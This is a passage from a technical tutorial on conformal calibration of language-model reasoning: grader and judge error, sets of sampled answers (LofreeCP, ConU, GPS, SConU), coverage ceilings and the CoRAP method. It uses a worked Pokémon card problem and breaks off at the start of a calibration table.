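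Answer matching rarely accepts a wrong answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common matching programs on mathematics. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but the programs accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and fewer than 60% on general science questions. Using a language model to recheck rejected answers raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, and over 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

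The matching program's settings can strongly affect which answers it accepts. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) ran four configurations on pairs of answers known to be mathematically equal, and two of the configurations disagreed on 53.4% of the pairs they both judged. On some inputs, such as answers with a unit or a percent sign, the acceptance rate ranged from 0% to 100% across configurations. Whether "33%" passes in the card problem may therefore depend on a setting the user never checked.

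Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic graders. In one, the original tests of a programming benchmark accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection found that only about half of these accepted programs were wrong. Formal checkers make almost no logical mistakes, but they check only the formal statement. A system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them was right in 84.5% of the cases it passed.

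Human labels can be unreliable. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 factual claims, and the students agreed on 73%. At least one student was wrong on each of the remaining claims, so their average error rate was at least 13.5%. Gpt-5-nano agreed with each student (76.5% and 77%) slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. This suggests that it was about as good as one student, but does not show that the model or the students were accurate.

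Steps can be labelled automatically, without human readers. The usual method samples several continuations from each step and marks the step correct if at least one reaches the right answer. In the card problem, a continuation might notice that the total of 104 is wrong and still reach 33, so the faulty step would be marked correct. A sound step can also be marked incorrect if the model makes later mistakes in every continuation. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared labels made from eight continuations per step with human labels and found accuracy between 61.0% and 66.5%. Discarding continuations in which the model explicitly corrected itself raised the accuracy to at most 71.0%.

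Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *SCAN* that these labels place the first error too early when the model struggles with the problem, and often too late when the model is strong enough to recover from the error. Late placement is worse for a guarantee about the beginning of a trace, because the calibration then counts some beginnings that contain an error as correct. The labels also require many continuations. Sampling eight for each of ten steps takes 80 per trace, or 16,000 for one trace on each of 200 problems.

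### How reliable language-model judges are

Judges are most accurate when they only compare an answer with a reference. *AutoVerifier* (2026) reports accuracy of 96.2% on a general benchmark for this task, 90.5% on a harder version and 86.8% on science questions. Among the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60–65% of errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted.

Judging a whole argument is harder. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 graded 48 olympiad proofs that all contained critical errors, and it passed 7 of them. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgments solved the problem. Votes help less than they would if judges were independent, because judges make similar mistakes. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine frontier judges were about as useful as two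 independent ones.

Newer judges may be better. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) used GPT-5.6-sol to look for reasoning errors. A human inspector checked 180 of the responses it flagged and found an error in every one. Of 30 responses that the model passed, 29 had no error and one was ambiguous. This is encouraging, but 30 is a small sample. Even if none of the 30 had an error, the 95% upper bound on the share of passed responses that contain errors would be 9.5%.

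Results for individual steps are more mixed. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a step verifier for systems that search for documents, human labels agreed with a language model's on 84% of steps. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), human inspectors changed 46 of 450 step labels, or 10.2%. *VersaPRM* (2025) found 83% agreement on traces that its labelling model marked correct and 70% on those it marked faulty.

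Graders sometimes disagree about the standard that reasoning should meet rather than about the facts. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) had language models audit 105 reasoning chains that an earlier check had certified. One auditor rejected 34 of them, 20 for gaps in the argument and 14 for errors, although 25 of the 34 had the right answer. The text given to the auditor left out some intermediate results, so some of the gaps may not have been in the original reasoning. Pairs of open-weight auditors agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

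A grader's accuracy on a benchmark may not carry over to the user's own problems. *Hard2Verify* (2025) points out that some benchmarks insert artificial errors, which may not resemble the errors that models make naturally. Accuracy can also vary with difficulty. In another study from the survey by Gupta and Joshi, a judge without access to reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. A user should therefore have people regrade a random sample of the actual calibration outputs.

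### How grading errors enter the guarantee

The method counts failures as the grader reports them. The true rate is

true failure rate = reported failure rate + wrong passes − wrong rejections,

where each term is a share of all problems. If calibration limits the reported rate to 10% and the judge wrongly passes 4% of all cases, the true rate may be as high as 14%. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only estimates the reported rate more precisely.

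A judge can have high overall accuracy and still substantially understate the failure rate. For example, if 14.3% of cases are failures and the judge misses 30% of them but never rejects good work, it reports a failure rate of 10% while giving the right verdict in 95.7% of cases.

An answer set passes if any attempt in it passes, so the chance of wrongly passing a set grows with each wrong attempt it contains. If all ten attempts in a set are wrong and the judge passes each independently with probability 4%, the set passes with probability 33.5%. In practice the errors would be correlated, which lowers this figure, but the user should still measure the judge's error on whole sets.

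Random labeling errors usually make the guarantee stricter than necessary, because when failures are rare, more passes than failures get mislabeled. Suppose a fraction η of the pass/fail labels flips at random. If the true failure rate is R, the reported rate is η + (1 − 2η)R. At η = 5%, limiting the reported rate to 10% limits the true rate to 5.6%. At η = 10%, the same limit requires a true rate of zero.

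*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) argues that noisy labels typically make prediction sets conservative, apart from some adversarial cases. Experiments with language models show this effect. *SCOPE* (2026), which presents a method for language-model judges that can abstain, flipped up to 20% of its calibration labels. The true error rate stayed below the 10% target, but the judge abstained more often. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of labels reduced the share of questions answered from 84.9% to 8.5%.

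That reassurance doesn't apply to a judge biased towards accepting. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims from descriptions of images, also found lower risk under random flips, but warns that systematic bias could lead to a threshold that is too permissive.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

The simplest correction is to reserve part of α for wrong answers that the judge passes. Suppose a system returns one answer per problem, and people regrade a random sample of 300 outputs and find 3 such errors. The 95% upper bound on their share of all outputs is about 2.6%, so the user can calibrate on the judge's labels at 7.4% to reach a true limit of 10%. This requires no assumption about which problems the judge gets wrong. If calibration uses Learn-then-Test, the calibration and the upper bound can each fail, so allowing 5% for each gives a total failure probability of at most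 10%.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, instead adjust the limit itself. Let h be the share of true failures that the judge flags and f the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. A true failure rate of α then corresponds to a reported rate of

α′ = f + (h − f)α.

With h = 0.9, f = 0.05 and α = 0.1, α′ is 13.5%. Since h and f are only estimates from a human-graded sample, the method subtracts a margin. For δ = 0.05, the reported rate must be below

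α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α²h(1 − h)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀],

where N is the number of judge-graded outputs, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and good outputs in the human-graded sample.

Suppose people have graded 500 outputs, 50 of them failures, and the judge has graded another 10,000. The reported rate must then be below 11.7%, which corresponds to a true rate of 7.9%. The binomial test on the 500 human grades alone allows 7.6%, so the judge's extra grades add almost nothing, mainly because f is uncertain. With a better judge, at h = 0.95 and f = 0.01, the limit corresponds to a true rate of 8.9%, which is a worthwhile gain.

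The method treats the human grades as correct and relies on a normal approximation that can be poor when the human-graded sample is very small or failures are rare. The user must choose the judge on separate data. Changing the threshold changes which outputs the system releases and may also change h and f, so applying the formula to one fixed setting is safest. Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference, which uses human grades to correct the judge's average without modelling h and f, typically had more statistical power.

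Multiple-choice problems allow another correction if the noise is known. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a model in which each recorded answer has probability β of being replaced by a random option. The coverage measured on noisy answers is then (1 − β) times the true coverage plus β times the average share of options in the set. If β is 0.1, the sets contain 30% of the options on average, and the measured coverage is 84%, then the true coverage is (0.84 − 0.03)/0.9, or 90%. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) extends this to other noise patterns, but assumes that the errors depend only on the true answer, which is false for a judge that errs mostly on hard problems.

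A judge can also leave doubtful cases to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled examples to set an uncertainty threshold that keeps the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives below a chosen limit. People would have to grade the cases on which the judge abstains, because dropping them would make the calibration sample unrepresentative.

### How many problems to collect

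Even with no calibration failures, the conformal risk control rule needs at least 1/α − 1 problems, which is 19 for α = 0.05. Learn-then-Test needs more. Its p-value with no failures in n problems is (1 − α)ⁿ, so a setting needs at least 59 problems to pass when α = δ = 0.05.

These are bare minimums. For split conformal prediction, the Beta distribution mentioned earlier shows how much coverage varies between calibration sets. Assume that problems are independent and scores have no ties. For each calibration score, the probability that a new score falls below it is then itself a random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The threshold is the kth smallest score, so its coverage is distributed like the kth smallest of n uniform numbers, which is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its standard deviation is

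√[k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))].

The table gives values for α = 0.1, along with the failures that Learn-then-Test allows for one setting at δ = 0.05.

| Calibration problems | Standard deviation of coverage | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets exceed | Failures allowed by Learn-then-Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 84.8% | 4 (4.0%) |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 86.4% | 12 (6.0%) |
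| 500 | 1.3 points | 87.7% | 38 (7.6%) |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 88.4% | 84 (8.4%) |

This variation makes it risky to use the calibration set to choose between scores. Suppose a user with 100 calibration problems tries 20 equally good scores and keeps the one with the smallest prediction sets. If sets are smaller only because their thresholds came out too low by chance, and the 20 results are independent, the chosen score's coverage will average about 84% instead of 90%.

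Learn-then-Test permits such comparisons if the user corrects for them in advance. Dong and colleagues divide δ equally among the families of rules they compare. With 500 problems, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, comparing four scores this way lowers the number of failures allowed for each score from 38 to 35.

Sharing δ between two families reduces token savings more when the calibration sample is small. Dong and colleagues had only 99 calibration questions for one task. With that many questions and α = δ = 0.05, the test allows one lost question for a single family and none when two families share δ. On that task, choosing between a learned stopping rule and a fixed token budget saved up to 11.6 percentage points fewer tokens than the better of the two would have saved alone. On the other tasks, the shortfall was at most 4.0 points.

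### What access each method needs

| Access | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- |
| Sampled answers only | Scores based on agreement between samples, sets of final answers, abstention |
| Token probabilities | Scores based on the model's confidence or entropy |
| Hidden states | Probes that predict correctness or the final answer |
| Full trace | Step grades, removal of doubtful claims, certified beginnings of traces |

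Early stopping also requires some control over generation, because the system must interrupt the reasoning and prompt the model for a provisional answer. Dong and colleagues list stopping rules, most of which use token probabilities or hidden states. They used open-weight models because they needed the token probabilities of every provisional answer.

Commercial models often provide more limited access, and some return only a summary of the trace. Guarantees about final answers are still possible, because a grader can compare the answers with a key. But a grader cannot see errors that the summary leaves out, so a guarantee calibrated on grades of summaries covers only the summarized steps, not the full trace. Providers also change what they return, so users should check the current documentation and a few actual responses before choosing a method.

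## Building a set of final answers from repeated samples

Even when a provider hides the trace and the token probabilities, a user can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. The system draws K answers to each problem, merges the equivalent ones and gives each distinct answer a nonconformity score. It then returns every answer whose score is at or below the split conformal threshold. A set counts as correct if it contains a correct answer, even if the reasoning that led to that answer is bad.

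### Scoring answers by agreement

The simplest score is one minus an answer's frequency among the samples. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculated that estimating the model's probability for an answer to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take 9,604 samples. But a conformal threshold only needs a good ranking of the answers, which a few dozen samples can provide.

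With so few samples, many answers have the same frequency, and the threshold has to admit or exclude them together. The method that Su and colleagues propose, LofreeCP, adds two terms that separate them:

score = −F + λ₁H − λ₂S.

F is the answer's frequency. H is the entropy of the frequencies divided by log K, which is 0 when all samples agree and 1 when they all differ. It therefore raises every score on a problem where the samples disagree. S is the similarity in meaning between the answer and the most frequent answer, measured by an embedding model. The most frequent answer gets no similarity bonus.

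Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, compare each answer with all the distinct answers:

score = 1 − λF − (1 − λ) × (1/C) × Σ sⱼFⱼ.

C is the number of distinct answers, including the one being scored, sⱼ is that answer's similarity to the jth distinct answer, Fⱼ is the jth answer's frequency, and λ is 0.5 in the experiments. For multiple-choice questions, *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − wP − (1 − w)F, where P is the model's probability for the option and F is the option's frequency. If the provider hides P, the user sets w to 0 and the score depends on frequency alone.

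Suppose ten samples for the Pokémon card problem give 33 five times, 31 three times, and 38 and 42 once each. H is then 0.507. Let λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.1, and let the similarity be 0.8 between 33 and 31, 0.6 between 38 and either 33 or 31, and 0.4 between 42 and any other answer.

| Answer | Count | 1 − frequency | LofreeCP | ConU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.246 | 0.645 |
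| 31 | 3 | 0.7 | −0.126 | 0.750 |
| 38 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.094 | 0.873 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.114 | 0.893 |

If the calibration problems give a LofreeCP threshold of 0.1, the set contains 33, 31 and 38 but not 42. Frequency alone could not have separated 38 from 42.

Similarity is a weak guide for numbers, because 31 is wrong even though it looks much like 33 as text. With λ₂ above 0.25, LofreeCP would rank 31 ahead of 33. For mathematics, it is safer to merge answers by symbolic matching and give similarity little or no weight. The user should also choose the weights before calibrating. Su and colleagues choose them on a validation set after computing the thresholds, so the choice depends slightly on the calibration data.

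Merging equivalent answers matters more when answers are phrases. In tests on two question-answering datasets, Wang and colleagues found that earlier methods' prediction sets contained an average of 8 to 9 responses before merging and 1.03 to 1.12 afterwards, so nearly all the apparent variety was rewording. Merging should be part of the calibrated procedure, because it may discard a correct answer by wrongly equating it with an incorrect one.

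With Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, LofreeCP's sets contained 2.19 answers on average at α = 0.2 and 1.08 at α = 0.3. In a separate comparison at α = 0.2, sets averaged nearly 6.5 answers with frequency alone and 4.27 with all three terms. Wang and colleagues tested ConU on seven models and four datasets, with ten samples per question. At α = 0.1, the average set size ranged from 1.03 to 4.28 answers.

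### Stopping when the set looks good enough

These methods draw the same number of samples for every problem, which wastes effort on easy ones. Conformal Language Modeling, the procedure that Quach and colleagues introduced in 2023, decides when to stop by looking at what it has drawn so far. It uses three thresholds:

1. Draw one response.
2. Reject it if its quality is below the quality threshold.
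3. Reject it if it is more similar to a response already in the set than the similarity threshold allows.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if the confidence in the whole set has reached the confidence threshold.
5. Repeat until the procedure stops or has drawn K samples.

Quality is the probability the model assigns to the response, adjusted for length. Set confidence can be the highest quality in the set, the sum of the qualities, or the number of responses.

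For the card problem, suppose the quality threshold is 0.1, the confidence threshold is 0.6, and set confidence is the sum of the qualities. The first sample, 31, has quality 0.2 and enters the set. The second is 31 again, so the procedure rejects it as a duplicate. The third, 42, has quality 0.05, which is too low. The fourth, 33, has quality 0.45 and brings the sum to 0.65, so the procedure stops and returns 31 and 33.

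The user can calibrate the thresholds by drawing and storing K responses for each calibration problem, then replaying the loop on these stored responses with every combination of thresholds. Learn-then-Test keeps the combinations that miss the correct answer rarely enough.

Ten values for each of the three thresholds make 1,000 combinations, and correcting for that many tests makes each test stricter. With 500 calibration problems, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a combination would pass under the Bonferroni correction only if it had at most 25 failures, or 5.0%. Quach and colleagues instead use Pareto Testing, which uses part of the calibration data to find and order the promising combinations, then tests them in that order on the rest. If half the data goes to the ordering, 250 problems remain and each combination may have up to 16 failures, or 6.4%. Among the combinations that pass, they choose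 the one with the lowest combined measure of set size and samples drawn after the first correct one.

The experiments used small models and at most 20 samples. A fine-tuned model with a GPT-2 text decoder wrote radiology reports from chest X-rays, T5-XL summarised news articles, and LLaMA-13B answered trivia questions. A radiology report counted as correct only if an automatic labeller assigned it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report. Over 100 random splits, the average error never exceeded the target. Averaged over the target error rates, the sets for trivia questions were less than half as large when set confidence was measured by quality as when it was measured by the number of samples.

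Su and colleagues later ran Conformal Language Modeling with Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA. The average set sizes were 2.29 at α = 0.2 and 1.28 at α = 0.3, slightly larger than LofreeCP's. On WebQuestions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, Conformal Language Modeling produced smaller sets than LofreeCP at α = 0.35 (4.54 answers against 5.33) and larger ones at α = 0.4 and above. The comparison somewhat favours LofreeCP because its guarantee is weaker, covering only the average over calibration sets.

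Most of these responses were a few words long. A reasoning model may write 5,000 tokens before each answer, so 20 samples would use 100,000 tokens per problem. Stopping early therefore saves many more tokens than it did in 2023.

### Predicting the number of samples in advance

If each sample were independently correct with a known probability f, choosing the number of samples would be easy. All k samples would fail with probability (1 − f)^k, which falls to α when k reaches ln α / ln(1 − f). At α = 0.1, a problem with f = 0.7 needs 2 samples and one with f = 0.1 needs 22.

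Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, predict f from the problem and use conformal prediction to correct for errors in the prediction. Their method, GPS, works as follows:

1. On separate training problems, draw many samples and train a small model to predict f from the problem alone.
2. On each calibration problem, record the position of the first correct sample, or K + 1 if none of the K samples is correct.
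3. Compute the predicted number of samples from the formula above, rounded up. The score is the number of further samples the problem needed, or 0 if the prediction was high enough.
4. Compute the split conformal threshold of these scores and add it to the prediction for each new problem.
5. Draw that many samples and return the distinct answers. If the number exceeds K, abstain.

If the threshold is 3, the system draws 5 samples for a new problem if its predicted f is 0.7 and 25 if it is 0.1. The set contains a correct answer exactly when the first correct sample is among those drawn, so a guarantee about the number of samples is also a guarantee about the set. The guarantee holds even if the prediction of f is bad, but the system will then draw too many samples or abstain too often.

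| | Conformal Language Modeling | GPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses the number of samples | During sampling, from the responses | In advance, from the problem |
| Thresholds to calibrate | Three | One |
| Extra data | Part of the calibration set, to order the combinations | Graded training problems with many samples each |
| Removes | Duplicates and low-quality responses | Duplicates only |
| Guarantee | With probability 1 − δ over calibration sets | On average over calibration sets |
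| If α is too strict | Abstains on every problem | Abstains on problems that seem to need too many samples |

Because GPS fixes the number of samples in advance, the system can draw them all at once, which uses hardware better than drawing them one by one. Calibration also takes less compute because sampling can stop at the first correct answer, although training the predictor adds some compute back.

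To compare the methods fairly, Shahrokhi and colleagues ran GPS at a stricter level that also gives a guarantee with probability 0.95. For a target of α = 0.1, that level was 0.066 with 330 calibration problems from GSM8K and 0.081 with 1,250 from MATH.

On MATH, GPT-4o mini produced a correct answer within 25 samples about 85% of the time. Conformal Language Modeling abstained on every problem until α reached 0.2, and still abstained on some until 0.25. The better version of GPS, which predicts f from a small model's internal activations, gave valid sets at stricter levels and generally needed fewer samples. GPS did less well on MBPP, a set of programming problems, probably because it had only 150 training problems. The two methods produced sets of similar size where neither abstained much.

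GPS counts an abstention as a success, because abstaining formally means returning the set of all possible answers. If it guarantees 90% coverage and abstains on half of the problems, the sets it returns may contain a correct answer only 80% of the time. On DS-1000, a collection of data-science programming problems, GPS at α = 0.3 abstained on 44% of problems with GPT-4o mini. Its overall coverage was 78%, but only roughly 60–70% of the sets it returned contained a correct program. Users therefore need the abstention rate as well as the coverage to judge how reliable the returned sets are.

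### The coverage ceiling

A set can contain only answers that the model produces, so coverage has a ceiling. Suppose that 60% of problems have a success rate of 0.7 per sample, 25% have 0.1 and 15% have 0. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among K samples is

0.60 × (1 − 0.3^K) + 0.25 × (1 − 0.9^K).

| K | Coverage ceiling |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 44.5% |
| 4 | 68.1% |
| 8 | 74.2% |
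| 16 | 80.4% |
| 32 | 84.1% |
| 64 | 85.0% |

By K = 8, nearly all the easy problems have a correct sample, and further gains come from the 25% of problems with a success rate of 0.1. The share of problems with a correct sample never exceeds 85%, so 90% coverage is impossible at any K unless the system sometimes abstains or returns something other than sampled answers.

Even a target just below the ceiling is risky. At K = 16, 19.6% of problems have no correct sample. With 199 calibration problems and α = 0.2, conformal risk control allows 39 failures, and the expected number of problems without a correct sample is also 39. About half of all calibration sets would have more than 39, and for those sets no threshold would satisfy the rule.

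The ceiling can be low even when there are few possible answers. Wang and colleagues drew ten samples per question from Qwen2.5-14B on MedMCQA, which contains medical entrance-exam questions with four options each. On about 33% of questions, none of the ten samples was correct. Ten random guesses would all be wrong only about 6% of the time. The model was evidently repeating the same wrong option, and more samples of that kind help very little.

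Suppose GPS's predictor perfectly identifies the three groups in the 60/25/15 example, and K is 25. At α = 0.1, GPS draws 2 samples for each easy problem and 22 for each hard one, and abstains on the impossible ones. The sets contain a correct answer on 77% of all problems, or about 91% of those answered. Counting the 15% of abstentions as covered brings the formal coverage to 92%. If the predictor gave every problem the same f, GPS would abstain on all of them, because more than 10% of the calibration problems have no correct sample.

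### Dropping the unsolved problems

Some methods, including ConU, remove calibration problems that have no correct sample, because the correct answer then has no score. ConU's guarantee depends on the explicit assumption that the new problem has at least one correct sample, which ConU tries to justify from the calibration set in an appendix.

The argument is circular. With K = 16 in the example above, a user with 199 calibration problems would drop the roughly 39 that have no correct sample and keep the other 160. The appendix treats the new problem as exchangeable with those 160 and concludes that it lacks a correct sample with probability at most 1/161, or 0.6%. But the new problem has not been filtered, so it is not exchangeable with the 160, and the true probability is 19.6%.

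The filtered calibration set supports only a conditional guarantee that, among new problems with a correct sample, at least 90% of the sets contain a correct answer. Over all problems, the guaranteed coverage is only 0.9 × 80.4%, or about 72%. A user cannot tell which problems meet the condition without already knowing the answers.

ConU's reported results probably describe this conditional guarantee too. Wang and colleagues report 100% coverage from ten samples on MedQA, another set of medical exam questions, even though LLaMA-2-7B's most likely answers were correct only 38% of the time. Full coverage requires a correct sample for every test question, which suggests that they filtered the test questions as well. If so, the experiment supports the conditional claim but not the claim of 90% coverage for new questions in general.

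LofreeCP, by Su and colleagues, rightly keeps problems whose correct answer is missing from the samples, although Wang and colleagues list it among the methods that drop them. It gives the missing answer an infinite score. If too many scores are infinite, the threshold is infinite too, and the guarantee requires the set of all possible answers, which is valid but useless. In the example, software that returned all 16 samples instead would cover only 80% of problems.

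### Promising only what the samples allow

A more informative approach is to keep every calibration problem and work out which error rates are achievable. SConU computes a minimum risk level by dividing the number of calibration problems without a correct sample by n + 1. With 39 such problems out of 199, the minimum is 39/200, or 19.5%.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, base their calibration method on the same quantity. They score each answer by its agreement with the other samples and the model's confidence in it, then set the threshold using conformal risk control.

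That rule adds 1 to the number of failures, so α must be at least 40/200 in this example. Li and colleagues state that any α at or above the minimum risk level is feasible, but no threshold satisfies the rule for a target between 19.5% and 20%. The difference of 1/(n + 1) is small for large samples, but with 19 calibration problems it would be five percentage points.

The experiments covered six datasets and five open-weight models, with 20 samples per question. Coverage usually fell short when the target risk level was below the minimum, and it met or closely tracked its target when the risk level was above the minimum. More samples lowered the minimum, with diminishing returns. Changing how answers were scored had little effect on coverage but changed set sizes, consistent with the theory.

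The user still has to choose α before seeing the calibration data. In the example, a user who instead always promised the lowest error rate that the rule allows on those data would return all 16 samples every time, with a true error rate of 19.6%. The promised rate would be lower than that for nearly half of all calibration sets. To avoid this, the user can estimate the lowest achievable error rate on a separate pilot sample, choose an α somewhat above it, and then calibrate on new problems.

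The same idea can set the number of samples. Wang and colleagues record how many samples each calibration problem needs before a correct answer appears, and take a conformal quantile of these counts. This resembles GPS without a predictor. In the 60/25/15 example, an 80% target requires about 16 samples, and no finite number is enough for a 90% target. In their experiments on TriviaQA and MedMCQA with a target error of 10%, 8.2% to 9.1% of test questions had no correct sample.

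SConU also tries to decline problems that the calibration set does not represent. It measures the entropy of the model's answers to the new problem and computes

p = (1 + number of calibration problems with at least this much entropy) / (n + 1).

The system declines to answer if p is at or below a chosen level. If the new problem is exchangeable with the calibration problems, the system declines with probability at most that level. With the level and α both at 0.1, the error rate among the problems it answers is at most 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%, slightly above the 10% target.

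The test can help when new questions differ from the calibration questions. When LLaMA-3.1-8B's answer sets were calibrated on psychology questions with a target error rate of 28%, they missed the correct answer on up to 83% of mathematics questions. The error rate fell to 15% after SConU declined the high-entropy questions. But no theorem guarantees this improvement, because a model that keeps repeating one wrong answer has low entropy and passes the test.

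A stricter version, SConU-Pro, does not count calibration problems whose own sets would miss the correct answer. Wang and colleagues argue that p remains a valid p-value. However, excluding problems can only lower p, so the system may decline ordinary problems more often than the chosen level allows.

### Allowing for answers the model has not given

Repeated samples also contain some information about what is missing. If most of the answers so far have appeared only once, the next sample is likely to be new. The Good-Turing estimator, a classical statistical method, makes this precise by estimating the probability of an unseen answer as

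number of answers seen exactly once / K.

In the card example, 38 and 42 each appeared once in ten samples, so the estimated chance that an eleventh sample would give a fifth distinct answer is 2/10.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) uses this quantity, the missing mass, for calibration. It also estimates how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass, which helps the system decide whether to continue sampling. A standard approximation of this reduction is twice the number of answers seen exactly twice, divided by K², where K is the number of samples. If three answers each appear exactly twice in ten samples, the estimated reduction is about six percentage points.

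The missing mass is the probability that the next sample will give an answer not yet seen, which is different from the probability that the correct answer is missing from the samples. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero. The estimate is therefore more useful when the model's mistakes vary than when it repeats the same one.

A user can build on it by adding "none of these" to the possible answers and counting it as correct whenever every sampled answer is wrong. Every calibration problem then has a correct option with a score, so split conformal prediction works at any α. The option's score could be one minus the estimated missing mass. In the card example this is 0.8, between the frequency scores of 0.7 for 31 and 0.9 for the two rarest answers. With a threshold of 0.85, the system would return 33, 31 and "none of these".

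The guarantee is now that, on at least 90% of problems, either a listed answer is correct or the set includes a warning that none may be. In the 60/25/15 example with K = 16, the set would have to include the warning on at least about half of the problems without a correct sample. If the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample on more than 10% of problems, the "none of these" warning gets the worst possible score on those problems. The threshold then usually rises to 1, and the warning appears in every set, so it gives the user no information.

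### When a set of several answers is useful

A set is most useful when someone can easily check its members. A reader given 33 and 31 for the card problem can count the cards and reject 31. A programmer can run five candidate programs on a good test suite, and a mathematician can send candidate proofs to a formal checker. In these cases, including a correct answer matters more than keeping the set small.

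A set can also settle a decision if all its answers lead to the same choice. If the question is whether the chance of drawing a water card is above one in four, 33, 31 and 38 all give the same result. But if the user needs the exact number and cannot check it, a set of two may not help much. Picking one at random would be right at most half the time if only one answer can be correct, and the answer sampled most often is usually a better choice.

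Wang and colleagues achieved modest gains in accuracy by automatically selecting the answer with the lowest ConU score from each set. Accuracy was 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points higher than with the model's single most likely output, across five models and three datasets. The gain seems to come from agreement between samples and probably has little to do with the conformal threshold. The lowest-scoring answer in a set is also the lowest-scoring answer among all the samples, so the threshold can change the result only by leaving the set empty.

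A set with only one answer can still be wrong. In one test of the basic method on MedMCQA with a target error of 34%, Wang and colleagues found that sets with one answer missed the correct option 34% of the time, compared with 11% for sets with three answers. A large set does suggest that the model is uncertain, and Li and colleagues propose using average set size as a measure of this. A set can also be empty. At α = 0.35 on TriviaQA, LofreeCP's sets contained 0.90 answers on average, so at least one in ten had no answer. Anyone using the method has to decide in advance how to handle those questions.

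There is less evidence on human users. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cresswell and colleagues as evidence that conformal sets improve human decisions. In another study, which Wang and colleagues cite, Cresswell's team warns that the sets can affect groups of people unequally. Neither of the citing papers includes a test of its own sets on people. A user who wants to show people several sampled answers should therefore run a small trial that compares their decisions, and the time they take, with those made when they see only the most frequent answer.

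## Sets that pair a correct answer with a valid trace

A set of final answers can contain the right answer without containing a sound argument for it. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often correct answers have invalid traces. They trained small language models on iGSM, a collection of synthetic grade-school maths problems whose solutions software can check step by step. The training traces were all valid and covered problems with up to 15 operations. On new problems of that difficulty, correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On the hardest problems, with 23 operations, the model answered 58.0% correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces, so a single attempt gave a correct answer with a valid trace only about 40% of the time.

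The gap was much larger for models in the same study that were trained on traces from unrelated problems. They correctly answered 82% of problems at the difficulty they were trained on, but never wrote a valid trace. Sets built from their samples could have high answer coverage without ever containing a correct answer with a valid trace.

CoRAP, short for Conformal Reasoning-Answer Prediction, counts a set as successful only if at least one response in it has both.

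### How CoRAP builds a set

The method comes from *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhao and Huai, 2026). It needs the model's token probabilities, from which it computes three scores:

- Sequence quality, Q, is the log-probability of the whole response (trace and answer) divided by its number of tokens.
- Set confidence, F, is the highest Q in the set.
- Answer quality, A, is the probability that the model gives to its answer once it has written the trace.

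A Q of −0.25 corresponds to a typical token probability of exp(−0.25), or about 0.78. Dividing by length stops Q from favouring short responses, but it also makes the answer hardly affect Q, which is a reason to score the answer separately. In a 200-token response with a one-token answer, lowering the answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.01 lowers Q by only 0.023.

The sampling loop uses three thresholds, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃:

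1. Draw a response.
2. Discard it if its Q is below λ₁. Otherwise add it to the set.
3. Find the response in the set with the highest Q. Stop if that Q is at least λ₂ and the same response's A is at least λ₃.
4. Otherwise draw again, up to K samples.

This is close to the loop in Conformal Language Modeling, but without the similarity threshold that removes near-duplicates. Merging responses with the same final answer would be a mistake here, because their traces may differ and only one may be valid.

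The loss for a calibration problem is

L = 0 if some response in the set has both V(r) = 1 and ŷ = y, and L = 1 otherwise,

where V is the admission function for traces, ŷ is the response's answer and y is the correct one. Learn-then-Test then tests a fixed list of threshold combinations with binomial p-values, and CoRAP uses the passing combination with the smallest sets on average.

### A small calibration

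Suppose K = 5 and a model gives these responses to the Pokémon card problem, in this order. A careful human grader decides which traces are valid.

| Draw | Answer | Trace | Q | A | Valid? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33 | Assumes that a third of the cards are water cards because there are three types | −0.25 | 0.97 | No |
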